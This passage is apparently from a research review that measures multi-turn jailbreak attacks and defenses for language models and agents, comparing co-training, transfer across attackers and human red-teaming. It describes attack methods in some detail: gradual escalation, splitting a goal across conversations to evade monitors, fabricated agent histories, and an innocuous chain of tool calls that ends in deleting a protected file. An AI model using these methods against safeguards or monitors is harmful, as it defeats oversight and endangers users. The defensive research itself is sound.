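An attack that has succeeded 3 times in 4 gets (1 + 3) / (2 + 4) = 0.67. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near 0.5 until there is enough evidence to move it. At the start of each round, both counts shrink by 10%, because the results came from an older version of the defender. If the system doesn't replay the attack again, the estimate drifts back toward 0.5 and becomes less certain:

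| Rounds without a replay | s | f | Estimated threat | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

DACE draws a random number for each attack from the distribution that these counts define, then replays the attacks with the highest draws. An attack with a high estimate usually gets a high draw. One that hasn't been replayed for a long time has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw too.

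DACE deletes an attack when its estimate for that attack is below 0.45 and the attack's counts add up to more than 2. A new attack stays in the collection after one lucky refusal, but a second refusal in the next round brings its counts to 0.81 and 1.9 and its estimate to 0.38, so DACE deletes it. The collection can't then be used to detect a relapse on that attack.

When Yu and colleagues tested later versions of the defender against attackers from earlier rounds, the attacks succeeded at most 1.88% of the time. That is consistent with little forgetting, but it doesn't show how much the replays contributed.

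### Gains over training on static data

Three of the studies compare co-training with training against fixed attacks or a fixed attacker. The first three rows of the table show how often disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded, and the last two show how often the defender answered harmless requests that looked like attacks.

| System and model | Measure | Original model | Static data | Fixed attacker | Co-training |
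|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 14B | Harmful, succeeded | 74.2% | 50.5% | – | 37.2% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful, succeeded | 69.6% | – | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful, succeeded | 70.1% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 14B | Harmless, answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | – | 96.9% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless, answered | 99.2% | 49.6% | 91.6% | 96.8% |

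Each study used a different judge, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

Self-RedTeam clearly outperforms static training here, but not on every test. On DAN, a set of prompts that ask the model to play a character without restrictions, attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time after co-training and 10.4% after static training. Liu and colleagues used direct requests for reinforcement learning, so the static version's training may never have included a disguised one. Some of the gain could come from training on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker was learning. Generating the attacks during training took 44% to 48% more time.

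In MAGIC, co-training made the defender easier to attack than either simpler method did, but it led to fewer unnecessary refusals. The defender trained on static data refused half of the harmless requests.

AdvGame gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of training the attacker, since the fixed attacker used for comparison also wrote new messages throughout training. Letting the attacker learn roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, reduced it from 15.0% to 10.3% on DAN, and barely changed it on HarmBench (5.1% to 4.7%). Other design choices had larger effects. When the judge scored replies instead of comparing them, the WildJailbreak rate rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. AdvGame normally generates its training messages and replies with a running average of each model's recent versions, and without that averaging the rate rose to 49.5%.

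On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame's defender also answered fewer harmless requests that looked like attacks, down from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker attacker, which gave the defender too little practice with such requests.

Yu and colleagues compare DACE mainly with other co-training methods, so their results provide little evidence of how much it improves on training with static data. On Qwen2.5 7B, disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded 6.8% of the time against DACE, 19.8% against MAGIC and 44.2% against Self-RedTeam, and DACE answered 99.4% of the harmless ones. The figures for MAGIC and Self-RedTeam come from the MAGIC study. The model that judged this test also supplied DACE's training rewards, but DACE also did best when GPT-4o judged attacks from PAIR, which succeeded 17.8% of the time against DACE and 25.3% against MAGIC.

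### Defenders trained on single messages in real conversations

X-Teaming, which plans and adapts whole conversations, is a much harder test for these defenders. The table shows its results against Qwen2.5 7B on HarmBench goals, with ten plans per goal. The first three rows come from the MAGIC study.

| Defender | Goals reached by at least one plan | Plans that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.9% | 50.7% |
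| Self-RedTeam | 89.9% | 50.4% |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 43.0% |
| DACE | 79.1% | 37.5% |

The protection from co-training on single messages carries over only slightly to conversations. DACE cut the success rate of disguised single messages by about nine-tenths, but that of X-Teaming's multi-turn plans by only about a quarter. With ten plans per goal, X-Teaming still achieved four goals out of five. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that single-turn co-training only partly protects against multi-turn attacks.

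Liu and colleagues ran their own test with 50 goals and three turns per conversation. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88% to 62% on Qwen2.5 3B and from 76% to 66% on the 14B model. On the 7B model it fell from 88% to 80%, but that difference is only four goals and could be due to chance. During training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless replies to nearly all of its own attacker's messages.

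## Do defenses trained on one attacker model hold against another?

Some do, but a defense's success against one attacker doesn't reliably predict its success against another. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, whose conversations come from ActorAttack. ActorAttack's success rate on HarmBench goals then fell from 79.0% to 21.4%, and Crescendo's fell from 60.0% to 12.0%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%.

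### Two datasets, two attackers

They also trained two other models, once on general data alone and once with each of two safety datasets added. XGuard-Train comes from X-Teaming.

| Model | Safety data | ActorAttack | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 79.0% | 60.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | SafeMTData | 21.4% | 12.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 21.4% | – | 79.2% |
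| Qwen2.5 7B | SafeMTData | 8.8% | – | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XGuard-Train | 18.2% | – | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 44.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SafeMTData | 8.9% | – | 93.7% (larger budget) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | XGuard-Train | 18.9% | – | 52.2% (larger budget) |

The Qwen rows are the easiest to interpret because X-Teaming had the same budget in all three. Each dataset protected Qwen against the attacker that produced it but did little against the other. SafeMTData left X-Teaming's success rate almost unchanged, and XGuard-Train lowered ActorAttack's by 3.2 points, or about five goals if the test used the usual 159. The protection did transfer on Llama 3.1 8B, where XGuard-Train more than halved ActorAttack's success rate.

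The 93.7% and 52.2% figures are not directly comparable with the baseline's 80.5%, because X-Teaming had 50 plans of up to ten turns in those two tests and only ten plans of up to seven turns against the baseline. The rise from 80.5% to 93.7% is therefore no evidence that SafeMTData made the model more vulnerable, and XGuard-Train probably helped more than the drop to 52.2% suggests.

The paper's text and table also give different results. The text reports 49.1% for SafeMTData and 22.6% for XGuard-Train, while the table reports 93.7% and 52.2%. The figures in the text may come from the ordinary budget, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy matters because a fall from 80.5% to 49.1% would mean that SafeMTData did protect this model against X-Teaming. The paper's headline claim of a 28.3% improvement over SafeMTData matches the averages in the text (20.8% against 29.0%),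 not those in the table.

Tuning may have raised the 91.8% on Llama 3 8B, because Rahman and colleagues chose X-Teaming's settings by testing them against that same SafeMTData-trained model, on a separate set of goals. Tuning can't explain most of the gap, though, since X-Teaming succeeded on 70.7% of those goals without its optimizer. Crescendo's 12.0% may come from a different setup. Rahman and colleagues call Crescendo closed-source, and they say they produced the ActorAttack result themselves but don't say this of the Crescendo result.

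### Seven attackers against one model

Miah and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing seven attacks on 120 harmful goals. All the defenses protect Llama 3.1 8B. NBF (neural barrier function) is a filter that tracks a conversation's position in an embedding space and blocks the conversation when it gets near a learned boundary. One of the attacks, AMA, uses analogy. In the restaurant example, it might get a full recipe for an ordinary hazelnut sauce and then ask for the same thing with walnuts.

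| Attack | No defense | XGuard-Train | Red Queen Guard | NBF | STAIR | TRACE defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3% | 30.8% | 85.8% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 7.5% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
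| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 74.2% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 23.3% | 28.3% | 31.7% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Average | 74.9% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 50.6% | 31.4% | 14.5% |

NBF stops nearly all ICON and ActorAttack attacks but barely reduces the success of X-Teaming or Chain of Attack. Red Queen Guard shows almost the opposite pattern and performs worst against ICON. A developer who tested either defense against only one or two attackers could have judged it strong or weak, depending on which attackers they used.

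The results also suggest that a defense does not always work best against the attacker that supplied its training data. XGuard-Train, which was trained on X-Teaming's conversations, more than halved the success rates of Crescendo, ActorAttack, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, none of which were in its training data, but X-Teaming still succeeded 58.3% of the time. Red Queen Guard was trained on 40 scenarios that all use one tactic, yet it resisted X-Teaming better than XGuard-Train did.

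General caution probably explains some of this. In the over-refusal tests, Red Queen Guard fully answered fewer harmless prompts than XGuard-Train did, and STAIR fully answered the fewest. A model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more unfamiliar attacks, so transfer results are hard to interpret without over-refusal rates.

### How the TRACE defense does on unfamiliar attackers

The TRACE defense has the lowest average attack success rate, 14.5%, but its training data came from five of the seven attackers. Only the other two, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, test whether its protection transfers to a new attack method. They succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time against TRACE, down from 80.8% and 48.3% without a defense.

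That is a real improvement, but the TRACE defense's lead over STAIR nearly disappears against unfamiliar attackers. Across the five familiar attackers, the TRACE defense averages 12.5% and STAIR averages 35.2%. Across the two unfamiliar ones, the averages are 19.6% and 22.1%, a difference of five goals out of 120 for Foot-in-the-Door and one for AMA. The stronger argument for the TRACE defense is that it matches STAIR on unfamiliar attackers while answering far more harmless prompts.

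The two held-out attackers also partly overlap with the training data. Foot-in-the-Door escalates gradually, much as Crescendo does, and gradual escalation is one of the cues the defender learned to list. Qwen3 32B, which writes most of the attack messages, also wrote much of the training data. When Miah and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen3 8B, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 89.9% to 15.0%, but AMA's fell only from 31.7% to 19.2%.

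A further test used AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-message attacker that develops its own strategies. The defense cut its success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 67.5% to 11.7% when the attacker had three attempts, and from 90.8% to 38.3% when it had ten, so the defense was less effective against a persistent attacker.

Miah and colleagues also estimate how much more work each success takes:

cost per success = average effort per goal / attack success rate

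Suppose an attacker sends the kitchen assistant an average of four messages per attempt and gets the recipe 80% of the time. The attacker then needs an average of five messages per success. If training cuts the success rate to 20% and the average attempt grows to seven messages, the attacker needs 35 messages per success, seven times as many. The TRACE defense multiplied this measure by 6.5 for Foot-in-the-Door and by 3.1 for AMA. The largest increase, a factor of 122 for ICON, is based on only two successful goals.

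### Defenses that learned from single messages

Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal representations behind harmful replies, transferred poorly from single-message attacks to gradual escalation. In the defense's original evaluation, unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks on each of ten goals, allowing up to ten turns and ten deletions of refused messages. The automatic scorer counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful, only slightly fewer than against the same model without circuit breakers.

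Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the scorer's judgments didn't always match their definition of success, so the exact rate is uncertain. But it could be near 3.8% only if the scorer was wrong about most of the successes it counted.

Their probe results suggest this probably happens because the model represents a harmful reply as more benign late in a Crescendo conversation, so the disruption doesn't start.

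Adding conversations to the training data may help. X-Boundary also changes internal representations, but it trains on multi-turn attacks. When Song and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with their own attack scripts, the success rate on one try fell from 62.1% to 18.1%. Fixed scripts are a weaker test than Crescendo, though. NBF cut the scripts' success rate to 24.0% on the same model, but in Miah and colleagues' tests, X-Teaming and Chain of Attack succeeded against NBF more than 85% of the time.

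### What seems to improve transfer

The evidence that training on several attackers helps a defense hold against unfamiliar ones is indirect, because no comparison here varies only the number of attackers. The TRACE defense combines varied attacks with written reasoning and trains in two stages, supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. After the supervised stage, the two held-out attackers succeeded against it 32.1% of the time on average. This was no better than the 30.4% against XGuard-Train, which used one attacker and no written reasoning. Most of TRACE's advantage on unfamiliar attackers appeared after reinforcement learning.

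Better evidence supports considering the whole conversation. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a defense that needs no training and so doesn't depend on any attacker's data. They compared it with PROACT and SAGE, two single-message defenses applied separately at every turn. The table shows success rates on HarmBench goals for X-Teaming and the tree-search attack Tempest.

| Defense | Tempest, Qwen2.5 7B | X-Teaming, Qwen2.5 7B | Tempest, Llama 3 8B | X-Teaming, Llama 3 8B |
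|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 100% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| PROACT | 2.6% | 63.5% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| SAGE | 4.9% | 86.2% | 6.7% | 17.5% |
| THRD | 2.1% | 4.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

All three defenses stop Tempest, but only THRD reliably stops X-Teaming. SAGE's 17.5% on Llama is misleading because Llama with SAGE refused 99.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

At each turn, THRD calculates a risk score:

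F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω

R is the risk of the latest message, from 1 to 5, and Ω combines warnings from the previous turn about the conversation's direction and the assistant's last reply. Suppose the storeroom message scores 2 and the earlier warnings add up to 3. The total is 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.25, so the earlier warnings give a harmless-looking message a high score. For an openly forbidden request, R is 5 and the history has no weight, because the message is enough by itself. THRD adds a penalty if the total hasn't fallen over three turns, then answers normally, answers cautiously or refuses.

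After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in that conversation. PROACT and SAGE had no such rule, so it may account for part of THRD's advantage. The rule could also hurt innocent users. A cook whose clumsily worded question was refused would have to start a new chat to get any more help. Ma and colleagues measured over-refusal on single prompts, so their tests couldn't measure this effect.

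Less drastic measures let the attacker continue. *D-Judge* (2026) found that blocking individual turns after detecting malicious intent still left a substantial attack success rate. It instead proposes rewording the target's replies, without changing their meaning, so that the attacker's judge gives misleading feedback. This can also fail, because an attacker that keeps refining its messages can partly compensate for a misleading score.

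### Attackers prepared for the defense

The attackers in these tests mostly adapt to the target's replies, which is different from preparing for a particular defense. Miah and colleagues used each attack's published procedure, with Qwen3 32B as the main attacker model. They didn't retrain an attacker against the finished TRACE defense, so the 14.5% figure doesn't estimate what an attacker retrained that way could achieve.

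X-Teaming also had only three plans per goal in that study, compared with its usual ten. If each plan were an independent try, using ten would raise its success rate from 20.8% to about 54% (1 − 0.792^(10/3)), though this formula overstates real gains.

Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker that knew the defense might avoid the eleven listed cues or plant text that manipulates the hidden assessment. The attacker could also combine existing methods, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrescendoX, so a defense tested against Crescendo and X-Teaming separately could still face a stronger attack.

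Training an attacker against its target can make a much larger difference, as SEMA-Auto's success against Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. Nobody has trained an attacker against the TRACE defense or THRD, and doing so would be more informative than testing them with another ready-made attacker.

### Goals split across conversations

Every defense discussed so far examines at most one conversation at a time, so an attacker can avoid all of them by splitting the goal among separate conversations.

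For the walnut sauce, an attacker might ask about allergens in one chat, how many kilos of walnuts to order each week in another, and how long cooks toast the nuts in a third. An honest guest could have the same conversation about allergens. Any defense that reads only that conversation must treat the guest and the attacker alike, however well it reasons and however many conversations it was trained on, because the evidence that would separate them is in the other two chats.

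Li and colleagues conclude that detecting attacks split across conversations requires a monitor that links the conversations and tracks the partial goals, the answers and how they fit together. They infer this from how the attacks work. They didn't measure how well linking works because they found no implementations suitable for the controlled experiments they ran on single-conversation attacks.

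Attacks that explore several branches pose a related problem, since each branch can look ordinary even though the search as a whole does not. A monitor can at least connect the branches through their shared goal and common history. Fully separate conversations may share only an account, and an attacker can remove even that connection by using several accounts or several companies' models.

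## Do defenses trained on attacker models hold against people?

No one appears to have directly tested whether defenses trained on attacker models hold against people. The studies behind SafeMTData, XGuard-Train, Red Queen Guard and the co-trained defenders rely on automated attackers and fixed prompts, and there seems to be no published result for any of these defenses against live red teamers or the MHJ conversations. In the 2024 Scale AI study, Li, Han and colleagues deliberately left out defenses optimized against a particular attack, so their results don't answer the question. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interactions with language models, describes effective defenses against multi-turn jailbreaks as scarce, so there has also been little to test.

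### A live test of a defender trained on single messages

An OpenAI study, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), comes close to answering this question. It trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, which tells a model which instructions to prioritize when they conflict. The system's instructions come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and finally anything a tool returns. For example, if a restaurant tells its assistant never to reveal a recipe and a cook tells the assistant to reveal it, the assistant should follow the restaurant's instruction.

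Each training task has an instruction with high priority, an empty slot for a conflicting message, and a short program that checks whether the reply obeyed the instruction. Training works like this:

1. An attacker model without safety guardrails reads the instruction and drafts a message.
2. It tries the draft on the current defender and sees whether the defender broke the rule.
3. It revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries.
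4. Its final message fills the slot, the defender writes several replies, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that obey.

The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the defender loses points for refusing those.

Guo and colleagues then had 127 paid workers attack versions of the model from before and after training. Each worker was assigned ten combinations of a system and a type of task, and could keep refining an attack. Each combination had a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 in total, which the successful workers shared. Harder tasks therefore paid more per success, and workers had a reason not to share their methods.

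| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the workers' success rate by about two-thirds, even though they tried harder against the trained model. The drop was 24.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly seven points, or somewhat more because the same workers and task types recur. The extra benefit of the monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each reply for violations, is less certain because it amounts to 19 broken tasks instead of 31.

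The three rows total 804 tasks, whereas 127 workers doing ten each would have done 1,270. The missing 466 tasks could have changed the rates, but the rows are similar enough in size that the gap doesn't obviously favor one system.

This is good evidence that training against an attacker model can protect a defender against people. On a separate test in which obeying the user was fine, the trained model's score fell only from 91% to 90%, so it didn't achieve this protection by refusing everything.

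But the study is limited evidence about gradual escalation, because its attacker model wrote one message per task and never held a conversation. The workers were new to the defender, but they attacked the same types of task it had trained on. Success on those tasks meant following rules that a program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret. A defender could learn to protect a PIN without learning to recognize a harmful set of instructions that a user assembles over six turns. The study also had no comparison model trained on the same tasks with ordinary, unoptimized messages, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the attacker.

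The workers' 11.7% isn't an upper limit on attack success, either. When Guo and colleagues froze the trained defender and trained a new attacker against it with reinforcement learning, the attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training.

### Why replaying human attacks is a weaker test

Live testing is expensive, but the MHJ conversations are free, so a developer can send the recorded messages to a new defender and count the harmful replies. This method has three problems.

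First, the red teamers wrote their messages in response to another model's replies. Suppose a red teamer got the kitchen assistant to call the walnut sauce smoky, then asked what makes it smoky. If a new assistant describes the sauce as sharp, that question makes less sense, and the remaining messages may fail even if the defense does nothing. All the MHJ conversations succeeded against their original targets, but Song and colleagues found that they succeeded only 40.2% of the time on a single try against GPT-4.1 mini. Song and colleagues' own scripts, which they selected because they worked on several models, did more than 30 percentage points better on that target. The scripts transferred better to a new target, which is a poor reason to conclude that they were better attackers than the people.

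Second, the dataset contains only successful attacks. It leaves out the approaches that red teamers tried and abandoned, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a person would succeed. It also includes only what worked on four particular defenses.

The third and most serious problem is that the recorded messages continue unchanged after a refusal, whereas a person changes the subject, tries another story or starts over. A defender that blocks the third message of every MHJ conversation would get a perfect score, even if a person could get around the block in two minutes.

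Replaying a recorded attack is therefore much more informative when the defender fails. A harmful reply proves that the defender is vulnerable, but a refusal shows only that it resisted that exact wording.

Guo and colleagues also replayed multi-turn conversations from human red teaming of earlier OpenAI models, in which instructions from different sources conflict. Training raised the share of correct replies to 95%, from 84% when the user contradicted the system and from 83% when the user contradicted the developer. The share stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted the system. Training on single messages therefore helped with conversations that people had written, though their attacks were meant for older models.

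The closest thing to a human test of models trained on SafeMTData used scripted attacks. Lu and colleagues trained several models on the dataset and tested them on Red Queen's scenarios, which Jiang and colleagues had designed in advance. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 25.0% to 0.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 49.5% to 22.0% on Mistral 7B. However, the fine-tuned Llama also refused 57.3% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, up from 13.7%, and Lu and colleagues warn that an attack success rate is unreliable when a model refuses that much.

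### A guard model that caught 98% of human attacks

The most impressive result on human conversations comes from a filter. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained guard models to classify a conversation as safe or unsafe from the user's messages alone, condensed into a single prompt using the layouts that Ha and colleagues had used for attacks. The guard needs much less compute this way, and the method also suits MHJ, which doesn't include the target's replies.

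The training set had 779 conversations, each with at least eight user messages. The 385 unsafe ones came from an existing set of multi-turn jailbreaks and from Anthropic's human red teaming. Kim tested a trained version of Llama Guard 3 on 195 long conversations, including 102 attacks from MHJ. It caught 100 of the 102 attacks. It wrongly flagged one of the 93 harmless conversations with the two list layouts and two with the code layout.

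Kim gives no result for an untrained guard on this subset, but Ha and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 without extra training on condensed MHJ conversations, and it caught only 41% to 43% of them. The comparison is rough because their set included shorter conversations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the training helped a great deal.

What the result can show is that a guard trained partly on one group of people's attacks can recognize another group's. It can't show that model-written attacks would have been enough, because Kim never trained a guard without the human ones. There are other reasons for caution:

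- MHJ contains only attacks, so the 93 harmless conversations must have come from somewhere else. If they differed from the attacks in subject or style, telling them apart may have been easy.
- The red teamers in 2024 faced no guard model, so they had no reason to hide their intentions from one.
- The figure comes from one training run. With 102 attacks, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate goes from about 93% to 99%.

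The same guard, Llama Guard trained on condensed conversations, caught nearly every human attack but only 17% to 25% of those in SafeDialBench, depending on the layout. A version trained on full conversations caught 75%. SafeDialBench is a larger collection of multi-turn attacks, and according to Song and colleagues, language models wrote its conversations. The two collections differ in other ways too, but success on human attacks didn't guarantee success on synthetic ones.

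### Live tests of other defenses

Human attacks on several other defenses give some idea of what to expect. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defenses. It included a competition in which more than 500 people tried to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. The table combines some of its results with those from other live tests.

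| Defense | What it learned from | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini after IH-Challenge | An attacker model's single messages | 11.7% of tasks broken |
| Circuit breakers | Single harmful exchanges | 51.7% of goals reached |
| Prompt-injection detectors | Known attack prompts and harmless ones | 123 successful attacks in the strictest setting |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | No training | 265 successful attacks |
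| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | No training | 178 successful attacks |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | No training | 69 successful attacks |

None of these defenses was trained on multi-turn conversations written by an attacker model. The counts in the last four rows also can't be used to rank the defenses, because they are given without the number of attempts.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the study's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants succeeded in every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human figure isn't directly comparable with Guo and colleagues' 11.7%. If each of 17 workers had an independent 11.7% chance against the trained GPT-5-Mini, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.883¹⁷). The real figure would be lower because some tasks are harder than others.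 A defense that stops most individuals can still fail against a crowd, and a jailbreak that one person finds can spread across the internet by the next day.

Developers' own reports of human red teaming are harder to use as evidence. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests from red teamers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models probably differ in much more than their safety data, so the comparison can't show which part of the training made the difference.

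### Should the protection carry over?

Defenses trained on attacker models might hold against people because a defender sees only text. If asking for a purchasing clerk's order list is a good way to get the walnut sauce recipe, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program wrote the request. Attacker models already use most of the tactics in Scale AI's list, and they can produce far more variations than a human team. A defender that has learned to check what the order list would reveal should resist the request from either source.

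The IH-Challenge result supports this and is consistent with findings in image recognition. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect them against attackers that adapt, but generating new attacks during training gives meaningful protection, at least against the kind of attack used. Guo and colleagues generated new attacks during training, whereas SafeMTData, XGuard-Train and the TRACE defense's dataset are all fixed collections.

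Automated attackers defeated all three defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* that had been trained on prepared attacks. A reinforcement-learning attacker beat circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench goals. Against MetaSecAlign, a prompt-injection defense, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while a search that adapted to the defense succeeded 96% of the time. People adapt too. Scale AI's red teamers, for example, worked out which words set off circuit breakers.

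Attacker models might also share habits of phrasing and pacing that people don't have, and a defender trained on their attacks could learn to recognize those habits instead of gradual escalation. Nobody has shown this for attacks, but something similar happened with harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues' synthetic examples reduced over-refusal much more on synthetic tests than on tests written by people, and the researchers suspect this is because the two kinds of text differ.

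Finally, automated results can rank defenses incorrectly, as they did in the Scale AI study, so a developer who chose training data by its effect on automated attackers could easily choose the wrong data.

Some transfer seems likely, because the tactics overlap and the one live test went well, but the size of the effect for multi-turn conversations is unknown. A defense like TRACE, which held X-Teaming to a 20.8% success rate, might hold people to 25% or to 70%, and no published result rules out either.

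### A test that would settle it

The cleanest experiment would compare two defenders that differ only in their training data. Both would start from the same model and train in the same way, for the same number of steps, on the same harmful goals and ordinary conversations. One would see the harmful goals in multi-turn attacks by attacker models, with corrected replies, while the control would see them as direct requests, with refusals.

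People and attacker models would then attack both:

1. Each attempt lasts 30 minutes, whoever makes it. A program can send many more messages in that time, so the researchers should log every message and also compare the results at equal message counts.
2. The attackers don't know which defender they face. Each person makes ten attempts on one defender and then ten on the other, with half the people starting on each. This gives them time to learn a defender's weaknesses.
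3. The attacker models are not the ones that produced the training data. Otherwise, a worse result against people might only mean that people are unfamiliar opponents.
4. Reviewers judge the conversations without knowing the defender or the kind of attacker.
5. Other participants use both defenders for legitimate tasks that begin like the attacks, such as asking about allergens. A defender that refuses everyone would otherwise win.

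Suppose the results looked like this (the figures are invented):

| Defender | Attacker models succeed | People succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 30% | 30% |
| Trained on attacker models | 10% | 20% |

Training lowered success by 20 points against attacker models and by 10 against people, so half of the protection transferred.

The number of human attempts needed to tell 20% from 30% follows from a standard formula:

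n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.3, this comes to about 291 attempts per defender. A test with one attempt on each of the usual 159 HarmBench goals would detect the difference only a little more than half the time.

The formula assumes independent attempts, but ten attempts by the same person are related because some people are better attackers than others. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how similar those attempts are. With ten attempts per person and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and each defender needs 422 attempts. That requires 43 people making ten attempts on each defender, or 430 hours of work. This is probably an overestimate, because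 having the same people attack both defenders cancels out some of the differences in skill.

Showing that the protection is weaker against people takes more data because it requires comparing two differences. With the invented results, each of the four groups would need about 526 attempts before correcting for repeated attempts. Automated attempts are easy to collect, however, and with ten times as many of them as human attempts, each human group would need only about 314.

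A developer deciding whether to pay for human red teaming could replace the control with a defender trained on human conversations. The developer would need to collect new conversations, since MHJ is small and incomplete.

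## How does a simulated user steer a tool-using agent toward a harmful action?

When the target model is an agent, an attack can succeed even if the agent's replies contain nothing harmful. If the agent can move money or delete files, the harm comes from those actions, and the agent may report only that the job is done.

Suppose an office agent may copy, rename and delete files but must never lose the only copy of the signed lease, which the attacker wants destroyed.

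| Turn | The user asks the agent to | Tool call | Copies of the lease left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put a copy of the lease in the scratch folder | Copy | 2 |
| 2 | Give the copy a shorter name | Rename | 2 |
| 3 | Delete the original, since there is a copy | Delete | 1 |
| 4 | Empty the scratch folder | Delete | 0 |

The agent's permissions cover all four calls. Deleting the original does no harm on turn 3, and emptying a scratch folder is normally routine. To see the problem on turn 4, the agent has to remember where the last copy is and what it is now called. A filter that reads only the agent's final reply would act too late, because the lease has already been deleted.

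The attack loop therefore needs a fourth participant, the environment. If Wₜ is the state of the environment after turn t and cₜ is the set of tool calls the agent makes on that turn, then Wₜ = E(Wₜ₋₁, cₜ), where E carries out the calls. The judge can inspect Wₜ as well as the conversation. In the lease example, the judge only has to count copies, but most harmful goals are harder to check.

### Simulated users and imaginary tools

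In these tests, a language model usually plays the user who instructs the agent. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is an early sandbox for this, with 132 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and finance. GPT-4o plays a user with a name, a personality and a goal that the agent can't see; some users are malicious and others are harmless. GPT-4o also simulates the tools by inventing the result of each call, and then judges the whole episode.

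Across 12 models, 49% to 71% of episodes showed at least one safety risk, counting both accidents and successful manipulation. Agents that used their tools less efficiently tended to be riskier, so the sandbox partly measures competence.

Simulated tools let researchers test an agent that controls traffic lights without connecting it to real ones. But the results depend on how well GPT-4o simulates the tools, and annotators found critical errors in the tool results of 6% of the episodes they checked.

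### Chains of innocent tool calls

STAC, short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, runs its tool calls in working software environments. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, build each attack backward from a series of tool calls. (They are not the team behind the survey of 45 attacks.) The process has five steps:

1. GPT-4.1 plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful.
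2. GPT-4.1 runs each call in the environment and repairs any that fail.
3. Qwen3 32B writes a harmless-looking user message for every call except the last.
4. These messages, calls and results go into the agent's history, as if the agent had already done the work.
5. GPT-4.1, now playing the user, has up to three live turns to get the agent to make the final call.

In the lease example, the agent would start with a record of having copied and renamed the lease and deleted the original. The live test would cover only turn 4, so STAC doesn't measure whether the agent would have cooperated with the first three requests. Li, He and colleagues argue that a real attacker could also fabricate a history, for instance by taking over an account. That is plausible for some systems, but an ordinary user would have to get the agent to carry out the first three requests.

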